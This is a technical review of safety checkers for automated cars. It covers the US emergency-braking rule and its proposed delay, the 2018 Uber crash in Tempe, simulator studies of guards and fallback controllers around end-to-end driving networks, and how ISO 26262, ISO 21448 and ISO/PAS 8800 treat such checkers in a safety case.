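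Carmakers do not yet have to comply with the rule. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation petitioned a federal appeals court to review it, and *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how the lawsuit and a government freeze on new regulations left carmakers uncertain about the rule. NHTSA had already corrected one of the pedestrian tests in November 2024. On 24 November 2026 it proposed to move the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032.

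NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposed delay to preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a procedure for confirming that the system can detect its own malfunctions. NHTSA is asking for data on false braking and its risks. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road-safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Both positions have some merit, since some people die at high speed when cars brake late, and the harm from early braking is unknown.

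### The Uber crash in Tempe

The worst outcome of trying to avoid false alarms was a death in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90 that was driving itself with a human operator on board, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and changed the classification several times. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting her path as if it had just detected her. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

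| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends; the software sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h) |

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". The company added it because the software produced too many false alarms, and it was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over. If the danger remained after the delay and hard braking could still prevent a collision, the car would brake hard. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would only warn the operator and slow down gradually. In Tempe, the delay used up most of the time left before impact.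 If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the delay, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 27 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Uber's radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These were the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that an ordinary checker would probably have saved her life.

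That left the operator as the only checker. She had been looking down at a phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety management among the contributing factors. Uber later removed the delay, changed its radar frequencies and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

A one-second delay is tolerable if something else can act during it. Uber's engineers could treat false alarms as the more pressing problem because they assumed that the operator would act in that second, which nobody could do in an empty car.

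### When the driver is a network

The arithmetic of false alarms is the same for a learned driving function as for a human, and the driver behind faces the same sudden stop. But the 49% reduction with AEB doesn't predict how much a checker would help a robotaxi. People often crash because they are looking away or have misjudged a gap, and radar still works when that happens, whereas a network and its checker may both miss the same obstacle.

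A good network also leaves fewer crashes for the checker to prevent. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas and found that the Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often. If a network's own crash rate were that much lower than that of the drivers in the PARTS data, a checker that prevented half of the remaining crashes would prevent one about every 100 million miles. In the pessimistic case, false braking would add one every 75 million miles, so the checker would cause more crashes than it prevented. This case is at the unfavourable end of a wide range, and the crashes prevented may be worse than those caused. Still, a false-alarm rate that is acceptable for human drivers may be too high for a good network.

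The human driver also limits the damage after a false alarm. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and a false alarm makes the one in front brake at 8 metres per second squared. If its driver presses the accelerator after half a second, the car has slowed only to 16 metres per second. A gap of 7 metres is then enough for a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If nobody intervenes and the car in front brakes to a standstill, the driver behind needs about 38 metres. A driverless car therefore needs a rule for ending a wrong intervention quickly. A latched design lacks such a rule because it holds the brakes until the car has stopped.

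Waymo's record shows that frequent rear-end crashes are not inevitable. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into its driverless cars 40% less often than into cars with human drivers. The rest of the car's behaviour has therefore made up for any false braking Waymo's validation layer causes. The study can't separate the layer's effect from the effect of a network that drives smoothly and leaves long gaps.

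The Toyota Research Institute has proposed a single checker, called Guardian, for both human drivers and automated systems from any company. Guardian, which the institute presented in detail in 2019, would keep the car within a safe envelope. Toyota took the idea from fighter aircraft, in which the pilot uses the stick to indicate what the aircraft should do and a computer works out how to move the control surfaces without losing control. Guardian would continuously blend its corrections with the driver's commands, much like a safety filter, instead of braking only at the last second.

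Guardian could also do more than brake. One of Toyota's test cars, driven by a human at the time, recorded a three-car crash on a California motorway. Toyota's engineers recreated the crash and concluded that Guardian might have avoided it by accelerating out of the way. To do that safely, a checker has to detect what is beside and behind the car and predict what other road users will do, so Guardian is much closer to a second driving system than to a small verified checker. The crash record of AEB is weak evidence for such a design, because Guardian would act earlier and more often, and in situations where the driver still had a choice.

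## Do guardrails make end-to-end driving policies safer in tests?

Crash data on emergency braking come from cars with human drivers. Tests of checkers on learned driving functions are much smaller, and most take place in simulators. In August 2026, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reported one of the most informative tests, of a safety filter called the KAUST guard. They put the filter around TransFuser v6, an end-to-end policy that combines camera, lidar and radar data, without changing the network's parameters.

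### Five limits on throttle, brake and steering

The guard examines each command just before it reaches the car. It combines throttle and brake into one number, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and uses a second number for steering. Five rules limit these numbers:

- The car must be able to brake in time for any obstacle on the path the network plans to follow.
- It must keep to an urban speed limit.
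- It must stop for a red light.
- It must give way to a pedestrian who is in front of it or about to be.
- It may steer less sharply the faster it goes.

For the red light, the guard first works out the highest speed from which the car could still stop before the line, v_stop = √(2ad), where a is the assumed braking and d the distance left. The upper limit on the throttle-and-brake number is then

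(v_stop − v)/v_c

where v is the car's speed and v_c sets how strongly the guard reacts. Suppose the line is 12.5 metres away and the guard assumes braking of 4 metres per second squared, so v_stop is 10 metres per second. If the car is doing 12 and v_c is 4, the limit is −0.5. A network that proposes light throttle gets half braking instead. Each rule limits only one of the two numbers, so finding the nearest allowed command just means cutting each number back to its strictest limit.

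The collision rule ignores obstacles outside a corridor around the planned path, so the guard doesn't brake for cars parked at the kerb. If the network is already steering round an obstacle, the corridor narrows so that the car can pass it.

The guard gets most of its information from the network's own outputs, including the object list and overhead map. But it also reads radar returns and brakes for anything solid on the path, even if the network has not recognised it. In one run, the network drove towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the radar rule stopped the car.

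### Fewer collisions, slower driving

The team used Fail2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator with 100 pairs of routes that average 219 metres in length. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road. The familiar version uses objects and layouts like those in the training data, and the unfamiliar version changes them. The car drove each route three times.

| | Familiar routes, no guard | Familiar routes, guard | Unfamiliar routes, no guard | Unfamiliar routes, guard |
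|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score (out of 100) | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

On the unfamiliar routes, the share of runs with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%. Collisions with static objects fell from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the share of runs in which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points.

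In 300 runs, the pedestrian figures amount to 19 collisions without the guard and 9 with it. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 9% of the time. The drop from 45 to 23 collisions with static objects is better evidence that the guard helps. The unguarded results come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so differences in how the two groups ran the simulator may also have affected the results.

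The driving score barely moved because it penalises delay as well as crashes. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each infraction. If the factor is 0.6 for a collision and 0.7 for a timeout, a car that clips a barrier and finishes the route scores 60. A car that completes 70% of the route, then waits behind an obstacle until time runs out, scores 49.

The success rate differs in that a run can succeed even if the car drove too slowly, according to *AutoAgent0* (2026), which uses the same benchmark. The guard can therefore turn a failed run into a success by preventing a crash, even if it makes the car late. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues want benchmarks to treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. That seems right, but the success rate doesn't show the guard's most common drawback, which is slow driving.

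The guard can't provide a better path. In one run, the network planned to drive into the oncoming lane, and no command that followed this plan was acceptable. The guard stopped the car, which stayed stopped until the run timed out.

The guard also causes failures on familiar routes. On Bench2Drive, where the scenarios are familiar to the network, the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, making failures about five times as common. If that 4.2-point loss is typical of familiar driving, the 10.6-point gain on unfamiliar routes outweighs it only when more than 28% of routes are unfamiliar. With the 1.0-point loss on Fail2Drive's familiar routes, the threshold is 9%. Both thresholds count a timeout as being as bad as a collision, so anyone concerned mainly with injuries would accept the guard at lower percentages.

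### A checker that also plans a way round

After an override, the car may be in a situation the network can't handle. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) criticises runtime checkers for ignoring this. *AutoAgent0*, from October 2026, describes a system that tries to get the car moving again. In its main tests, the learned driving function is SparseDriveV2, which uses six cameras. The checker has a separate learned detector with its own camera, lidar and radar, and works as follows:

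1. The network proposes a set of trajectories, each covering the next 4 seconds.
2. The detector lists the objects around the car, and further checks compare camera with lidar data to find missed objects and false detections.
3. A rule-based verifier rejects any trajectory predicted to hit a vehicle or static object within 1.5 seconds or a pedestrian within 3, or longer if the car needs more time to stop. It scores the others on time to collision, progress and lane keeping, and rejects those below 0.43 out of 1.
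4. If no trajectory passes, Anthropic's Opus 5 model looks at the front-camera view and picks one of up to 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing on the left.
5. Ordinary software generates versions of that manoeuvre for the verifier to check. If they all fail, the model learns why and picks again, up to three times in all. If nothing passes, the car brakes.

The verifier doesn't prove that a trajectory is safe. Time to collision and progress each contribute up to 5/12 of the score, and lane keeping up to 2/12. A trajectory that comes too close to another vehicle can still score 7/12, or 0.58, and pass. However, a time-to-collision failure involving a pedestrian reduces the score to zero.

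The developers added the parts one at a time and averaged the results over Fail2Drive's familiar and unfamiliar routes:

| System | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier, braking after a rejection | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With improved object detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery planning as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The full system with perfect object data | 90.3% | 0.110 |

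The verifier alone prevented 79% of collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes successfully. Better detection improved both results because the verifier missed fewer real objects and braked less often for objects that weren't there. Adding recovery planning raised the success rate again but nearly tripled the collisions, since moving past an obstacle is riskier than staying behind it.

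Changing the verifier's minimum score has a similar effect. The developers tried six settings of the full system on 34 routes:

| Minimum score | Collisions | Timeouts | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 29 |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 28 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 26 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 22 |

The strictest setting prevented every collision, but the car timed out on more than a third of the routes. The three middle settings had similar results, and the test covered too few routes to rank them.

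The developers also put six other checkers around SparseDriveV2, and all six lowered its success rate. With a checker based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rate fell from 63.8% to 55.6%. The car braked only if the braking plan scored higher than the network's own plan, so this did not test the rules as a hard limit. In one run the checker issued a braking request for animals crossing the road, but the network's plan scored higher and the car hit them.

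Another of the six checkers slowed the car when the network's scores for its own trajectories suggested uncertainty. The success rate fell to 46.3%, and in one run the warning was too brief to trigger braking before the car hit a pedestrian. These results are a reason for caution about any design that relies on confidence to decide which system should drive, as NVIDIA's evaluator does according to Huang's description.

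The full system is too slow for a real car. A recovery request to Opus 5 typically took 4.2 seconds, and the simulator paused until the response arrived. At 10 metres per second, a real car would travel 42 metres in that time. The developers accept that their results don't show the car would be safe during that delay, and say it would need a separate low-level safety system.

### Weaker networks gain more

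*AutoAgent0* also reports results for UniAD, the weakest of the three networks, and BridgeDrive, the strongest. On unfamiliar routes, the checker raised UniAD's success rate from 27.6% to 69.0% and BridgeDrive's from 75.0% to 85.3%. On familiar routes, BridgeDrive's rate rose only from 95.0% to 95.3%. *BridgeGuard* (2026), which builds collision correction into the planner, also reports larger improvements for a planner that crashed more often without the correction.

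A large percentage reduction can therefore mean that the original network was poor. *SafetyNet* cut collisions by 95%, from 91.5 per 1,000 simulated miles (one every 11 miles) to 4.6 (one every 217). Its fallback layer also cut uncomfortable braking by 92%, so a checker doesn't always make the ride rougher. The team then drove a real car with the system in San Francisco.

Some driving networks are so weak that they still fail most routes with a checker added. *GuardAD* (2026) describes a guard for a language model that drives. In simulation, the guard raised the share of successful routes from 8.46% to 12.32%.

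### Lane changes and model cars

The designs so far check commands or trajectories against rules. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested Simplex-Drive, a full Simplex architecture, in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*. A network trained by reinforcement learning changes lanes in dense traffic, and the fallback controller is based on velocity obstacles. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if the other vehicle kept its present velocity. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 25 metres behind another travelling at 15, its velocity is in this set because the two would collide in 5 seconds.

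Chen and colleagues proved the design correct and report that it always kept the simulated car safe, with no loss of performance. *Runtime assurance of learning based lane changing control* reports similar results for a similar design in the SUMO highway simulator. But simulated drivers follow programmed rules, so they are less likely than real ones to break the assumptions of a proof.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested a checker on one-tenth-scale racing cars in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. The checker calculates every position the car could reach in the next second if it holds its current command. If any of these positions touches a wall or a traffic cone, a fallback controller takes over and steers towards a gap. The neural network regains control once its proposed commands have been safe for 1.25 seconds.

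Of 1,440 simulated runs with cones, 93 ended in a collision. Some of these crashes may have happened because the prediction leaves out the fallback controller, the shortcut Miller and colleagues warn against. More than half of the collisions happened at the highest speed with networks trained by imitation, and predicting further ahead eliminated these. A longer study, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), reports that Simplex prevented every collision for one conventional path-following controller.

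There were no collisions in 80 runs with physical model cars and no cones. But the network drove only 9% to 26% of the time, depending on which network and settings were used. Most of the track was less than a metre wide, so the car's predicted path over the next second often touched a wall. These runs are therefore mainly evidence about the fallback controller, which nobody had verified.

In *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots*, Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues blended two controllers on their model car, DeepNNCar, because neither was reliable everywhere. A neural network was safer on straights, and a simple lane-detection program was safer in bends. When their steering angles differed by more than a set amount, the car used 80% of the network's angle plus 20% of the program's. If the network proposed 10 degrees and the program 30, the car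 would steer at 14.

The car crossed the track boundary 40% less often with this method than with the network alone, and 60% less often when reinforcement learning chose the percentages. The method has no proof, and both controllers used the same camera. The lane program identified the type of track correctly in 89.6% of test images. The extra computation lengthened the control cycle from 80 to 130 milliseconds, and a full-size car moving at 20 metres per second would travel another metre in the added time.

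The 2025 study by Nesti and colleagues, from Giorgio Buttazzo's group in Pisa, included tests of a checker on a small rover in a laboratory corridor. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the checker limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the checker ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but the researchers did not measure a collision rate.

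Guardrails can also slow a vehicle down. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the checker kept a small robot within 0.9 metres of its path, as intended. However, the robot's average speed fell on a square path, and a rule against switching too often could keep the fallback controller running for more than 12 seconds.

### Learning a margin from prediction errors

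A filter's model of the car is never exact. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, set the safety margin from the model's past errors, a method called conformal prediction. They applied it to cruise-control policies that follow another car:

1. They compared 500 of the model's predictions, each a tenth of a second ahead, with what the simulated car did next.
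2. They sorted the errors by size and took the 451st, which a new error should stay below at least 90% of the time under the same conditions.
3. They added this error to the required gap, which increased it by about 9 centimetres.
4. While driving, the filter raised the margin if recent errors were larger.

The gap had to stay above 3 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. The team ran 2,400 simulated episodes per filter, some with a heavier car, a slope or a weaker response to commands. With the adaptive filter, the gap stayed large enough in 94.3% of episodes, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary barrier-function filter that used a single model of the car. The adaptive filter also changed fewer commands (6.63% versus 8.11%).

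A simpler filter, which required the command to be safe under all eight models in a fixed list, did better still, succeeding in 99.0% of episodes. In a separate speed test, the adaptive filter took 21% less time per step but was again less safe. No episode with any of the filters ended in a collision, so the study measures how well the filters kept a following distance, not how many crashes they prevented.

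The 90% figure also applies to one prediction at a time, and an episode has up to 500 predictions. Turning that figure into a safety guarantee for even a single step would require a margin of about 17 centimetres, nearly twice the filter's initial margin.

### How much carries over to real roads

The table lists the main studies. All are simulations except SafetyNet's drives in San Francisco and the tests on model cars and the rover.

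| Study | Design | What the checker used | Safety gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patiño Idarraga and colleagues | Five rules limit the command | The network's outputs and radar | Pedestrian collisions in 3.0% of unfamiliar runs, down from 6.3% | Slow driving in 92.0% of runs, up from 72.3% |
| *AutoAgent0* | Verifier and recovery planner | A separate learned detector and a map | 0.145 collisions per route, down from 0.445 | Delays of about 4 seconds during recovery |
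| *SafetyNet* | Rules replace bad trajectories | The planner's own perception | 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, down from 91.5 | 29.5% more passive driving |
| Chen and colleagues | Simplex with a velocity-obstacle fallback | Positions and speeds of other vehicles | Safe throughout the simulations | No loss of performance reported |
| Musau and colleagues | Reachability check and fallback | Known positions of walls and cones | No collisions in 80 runs on real model cars | Network in control 9% to 26% of the time |
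| Ramakrishna and colleagues | Blend of two controllers | The network's camera | 40% to 60% fewer boundary crossings | Control cycle of 130 ms, up from 80 ms |
| Nesti and colleagues | Speed zones and a stop | The network's lidar | Stopped for a sudden obstacle | A person had to approve the restart |
| Zhou and colleagues | Filter with a learned margin | Exact simulator data | Gap kept in 94.3% of episodes, up from 74.4% | 6.63% of commands changed |

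Most of these checkers shared the network's perception or received perfect data, so the tests mainly show that a checker can correct bad decisions about objects that are already in its input. AutoAgent0 is the main exception, but part of its advantage may come from its checker having lidar and radar while the network has only cameras. In a small number of runs, Synergistic Simplex's lidar checker stopped for obstacles the network had missed.

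The benchmarks are also far too short to measure unnecessary interventions at the rates that matter on the road. The KAUST guard's 300 unfamiliar runs cover about 66 kilometres in total, with a staged hazard on every route. By the rule of three, showing that a checker brakes unnecessarily less than once in 100,000 miles would take about 300,000 miles with no unnecessary braking.

The percentages also can't be applied directly to a good robotaxi, because even with the guard, TransFuser v6 collided as often as once every 1.6 kilometres on unfamiliar routes. Terrosi and colleagues found that a better network's remaining crashes can be harder for a checker to prevent.

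Training a policy further with its checker running can reduce how often the checker intervenes. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a filter that changed 13.7% of a policy's actions in simulation. After further training with the filter running and a penalty for each correction, the filter changed 6.1%. Companies that use checkers on public roads could report the same figure over millions of miles, but they publish few intervention rates.

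## Can the checker carry the safety case under road vehicle standards?

Before a driverless car goes into service, its manufacturer usually prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe. Engineers who favour a small verified checker want to base most of this argument on the checker and claim as little as possible about the neural network. ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, has a rule that seems to allow this.

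ISO 26262 is not a law in the European Union or the United States, but it has indirect legal influence, as Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. A manufacturer facing a liability claim is in a stronger position if it followed industry best practice, and many experts treat the standard as a record of that practice.

### How a hazard gets its ASIL

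Engineers begin with a hazard of the whole car, such as failing to brake for the vehicle ahead, and rate it in three ways:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently) and reflects how often the car is in a situation where the failure could do harm.
- Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and reflects whether people can still avoid the harm.

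Schildbach gives a simple way to get from these ratings to an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). If any rating is zero, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. Otherwise, engineers add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower gives QM. The ratings in this table are illustrative:

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
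|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised car fails to brake for the vehicle ahead | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Driverless car fails to brake for the vehicle ahead | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Driverless taxi runs a red light | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Driverless car brakes hard for no reason, with traffic behind | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | ASIL B |

Only controllability differs between the first two rows. Schildbach expects it to rise to C3 for most hazards once nobody in the car can take over, so a driverless car would have many ASIL D requirements.

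ASIL D is very hard for a learned driving function to meet. Like DO-178C in aviation, the standard relies on engineers tracing written requirements through to the code, which they can't do for a trained network. Schildbach describes an exception for components with a long service record, but for ASIL D the record must show less than one incident per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours without an incident. At 30 miles per hour, that is 90 billion miles, about 400 times what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by March 2026. Strictly, the software also could not change during those hours.

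### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

ASIL decomposition offers a way round this. ISO (2018) covers it in Part 9 of the standard. Engineers replace one requirement with two redundant ones, give them to separate parts of the system, and develop each part to a lower level. An ASIL D requirement can split into:

- ASIL C and ASIL A;
- ASIL B and ASIL B;
- ASIL D and QM.

If QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D count as 1 to 4, each pair adds up to 4. Engineers write the original level in brackets, as in "ASIL B(D)", because some work must still meet that level. For example, they must integrate and test the combined parts to ASIL D.

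*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) sets out the two conditions for decomposition. Each part must be able to achieve the safety goal by itself, and the parts must be sufficiently independent. If they are not independent enough, both inherit the full ASIL D.

The third split suits a checker best. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of machine learning in cars, reports that Heckemann and colleagues applied it to a "safety cage", a simple mechanism that monitors a complex control function. Developers can then build the control function under ordinary quality management and the cage to a higher ASIL.

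It is easy to assign the wrong integrity levels to a component and its monitor. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing a hard-to-verify AI component, responsible for an ASIL D function, with a monitor that engineers verify to a lower level such as ASIL B. With an ASIL B monitor, the split is permitted only if the AI component also meets ASIL B, so a QM component would not be enough.

### "Do not collide with the vehicle ahead"

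Selvaraj and colleagues start from a goal of this kind for their verified safety controller. The car must keep a safe distance from objects in front so that it never hits them. With a QM learned driving function and an ASIL D checker, the safety argument would go as follows:

1. The hazard analysis gives the goal ASIL D, as in the second row of the table.
2. The learned driving function has to propose commands that keep a safe distance, at level QM(D).
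3. The checker and fallback controller have to block any command that would lead to a collision with the vehicle ahead, and brake instead, at level ASIL D(D).
4. Engineers list everything this second requirement depends on. The list includes the sensor that measures the gap, the software that interprets its readings, the stopping-distance calculation, the switch and the brakes. All of these inherit ASIL D.
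5. Engineers show that no failure of the learned driving function can disable anything on that list.

The developers can then retrain the network as often as they like without reopening this part of the safety case.

The fourth step requires most of the work. Selvaraj and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the components that sense and assess the situation, and those also need ASIL D. If the checker took the position of the vehicle ahead from the learned driving function's object list, the part of the network that produces the list would also inherit ASIL D, and the split would have no benefit.

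### What independence means

Independence rules out common-cause failures, which disable the learned component and its monitor at once, and cascading failures, in which a fault in one spreads to the other. In the procedure described in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), engineers analyse both kinds of failure and remove their causes. They can then treat the learned component as not related to safety, and the monitor takes on the ASIL that the component would have had.

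Schildbach lists protections against failures that cascade from one program to another: protected memory, enforced timing, and end-to-end checks that detect corrupted messages between computers. Simplex uses similar memory and timing protections. If two programs share a computer without such protections, developers must build both to the higher of their two safety levels.

Common causes are harder to exclude. An engineer can find a shared power supply on a circuit diagram, but two perception systems can have separate power, chips and cameras and still both fail in fog. Nothing is broken in that case, so an analysis that covers only faults would pass the design. Sari and Reuss therefore propose extending the analysis to technological shortcomings of this kind.

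With the D and QM split, the safety argument relies only on the checker, so the checker must meet the requirement by itself. A checker that can't detect a lorry in fog doesn't meet it, whether or not the network has the same weakness. With the B and B split, the argument relies on both parts, so safety depends directly on how often they miss the same vehicle.

Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose building the redundancy into the network. Separate branches for different sensors feed a shared internal representation, so if one sensor fails, the others still supply information. The researchers compare this to ASIL decomposition but leave the verification of independence to future work. The design may well make the network more robust, but independence would be difficult to show because every branch depends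 on the same shared representation and later layers, and a fault there would affect them all. In the suggested implementation, a single image network even processes the camera and lidar data together.

### What the split leaves uncovered

The checker must achieve the goal by itself, which rules out many existing systems. Emergency braking that prevents collisions only at low speeds doesn't meet this condition in a car that travels at 100 km/h. Even if its developers followed every process rule for ASIL D, it wouldn't prevent a collision at that speed.

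In driver assistance, a much simpler checker can be enough. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, gives the example of a lane-keeping assistant. A driver can't control a sudden, extreme turn of the steering wheel even with both hands on it, so preventing one is an ASIL D requirement. A limit on the steering force meets this requirement without any cameras. A gentler drift out of the lane is usually left to the driver to correct and rated QM, and developers can show by road testing that it happens, say, no more than once in 1,000 hours. openpilot's firmware limits work in a similar way.

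Werling and colleagues conclude that this separation fails from Level 3 upwards, because the driver is no longer a dependable backup. Every component that helps detect and respond to a dangerous situation then has to meet strict requirements. The checker needs perception, which is the hardest part to verify.

A checker also covers only the hazards it checks for. One that only measures the gap ahead would let a car run a red light on an empty road. That hazard has its own ASIL D requirement, and if no other component shares it, the learned driving function must meet the full ASIL D itself. The designers can add a red-light rule to the checker, but the checker must then recognise traffic lights and work out which one applies to the car's lane, both to ASIL D.

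They can also change the product so that the hazard doesn't arise. Werling and colleagues say this usually reduces risk the most. For example, BMW's system doesn't have to handle traffic lights because it works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. A robotaxi company can't avoid them as easily.

Werling and colleagues' framework has a separate requirement that the system avoid unnecessary braking above a comfortable level in a given scenario. This requirement can be rated anywhere from QM to ASIL D. Decomposition doesn't help much, because a second component that can brake the car adds another source of false alarms. The checker therefore has to meet this requirement as well as the requirement to brake when necessary.

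The learned driving function can also brake for no reason, and a checker that checks only for collisions ahead won't prevent this. One solution is to limit the network to gentle braking and let only the checker brake hard. Selvaraj and colleagues' controller can already brake harder than the driving function it supervises, because comfort limits apply to normal driving. The drawback is that if the network recognised that a child was about to run into the road, it could not brake hard until the checker also detected the danger.

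The QM part can't serve as the backup. If the checker's computer fails in a driverless car, the learned driving function may still be working, but the safety case includes no claims about it. Something else with a suitable ASIL has to stop the car, which is one reason driverless designs add a third channel. Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 was designed mainly for fail-silent functions, and that the 2018 edition was due to treat availability as a separate property.

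### Failures without a fault

A checker that meets ASIL D in every respect can still miss a pedestrian. An ASIL determines how thoroughly developers must guard against faults, such as a coding error or a broken chip, and does not set a detection rate. According to ISO's summary of Part 9, the standard covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and does not address "nominal performance", meaning how well a system works when nothing is wrong.

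Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within 1 metre. No current perception system can meet it every time. Under ISO 26262, developers are expected to fix each error they find, but a perception system will always have some errors left. The standard also takes the function's specification as given. If nobody specified that the car should slow down for potholes, hitting one at speed is not a malfunction.

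ISO 21448 (2022) covers these "functional insufficiencies", such as a camera that works as designed but can't pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk and keep monitoring cars after release. They can add a different type of sensor, improve the algorithm or restrict where the system operates. A checker with its own sensors is therefore one option, but the standard doesn't require one. For Level 3 automation and above, ISO 21448 suggests dividing an acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for its components. Werling and colleagues complain that the standard is vague about how to do this.

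Their own method starts from a target that the car must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers. For a sudden event such as another vehicle cutting in, they calculate the injury rate as

λ_injury = λ_s × p_b × p_c × p_i

where λ_s is how often the event happens, p_b is the probability that the system responds wrongly, p_c is the probability that a wrong response leads to a collision, and p_i is the probability that the collision causes an injury. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once every 10 hours, half of the wrong responses lead to a collision, and a tenth of those collisions cause a severe injury. If the designers allow one severe injury from cut-ins per 100 million hours, the system may respond wrongly to at most 1 cut-in in 500,000.

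The designers can then divide this figure among redundant components, counting what each one contributes. An example in BMW's framework uses a majority vote like Mobileye's, with three sensors that miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, the estimated chance that the car fails to brake is about 1 in 90,000. This approach gives some credit to every channel, whereas the D and QM split gives all of it to the checker.

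### Standards for AI and for whole vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its subject as whether people can trust the AI system's decisions. The paper also quotes the statement in ISO/PAS 8800 that detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk from AI are not yet possible. ISO/PAS 8800 instead focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project.

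Hawkins (2025) lists the main requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Developers must take sufficient measures to reduce the risk from AI errors and argue that the combination works. These measures may be architectural, part of the development process, or both. An independent checker is an architectural measure, so a developer could comply without one by making a strong enough argument for development measures such as better training data.

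Developers must also tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle in which conditions the AI system falls short. In Hawkins' example, a network that recognises stop signs meets its accuracy requirement only up to the middle of the tested range of artificial haze. The vehicle team must then handle thicker fog, perhaps with a checker or by not driving in it. Hawkins also treats false detections as a hazard. One requirement allows the network to detect a non-existent stop sign in up to 1% of frames, so other software has to combine several frames before the car brakes.

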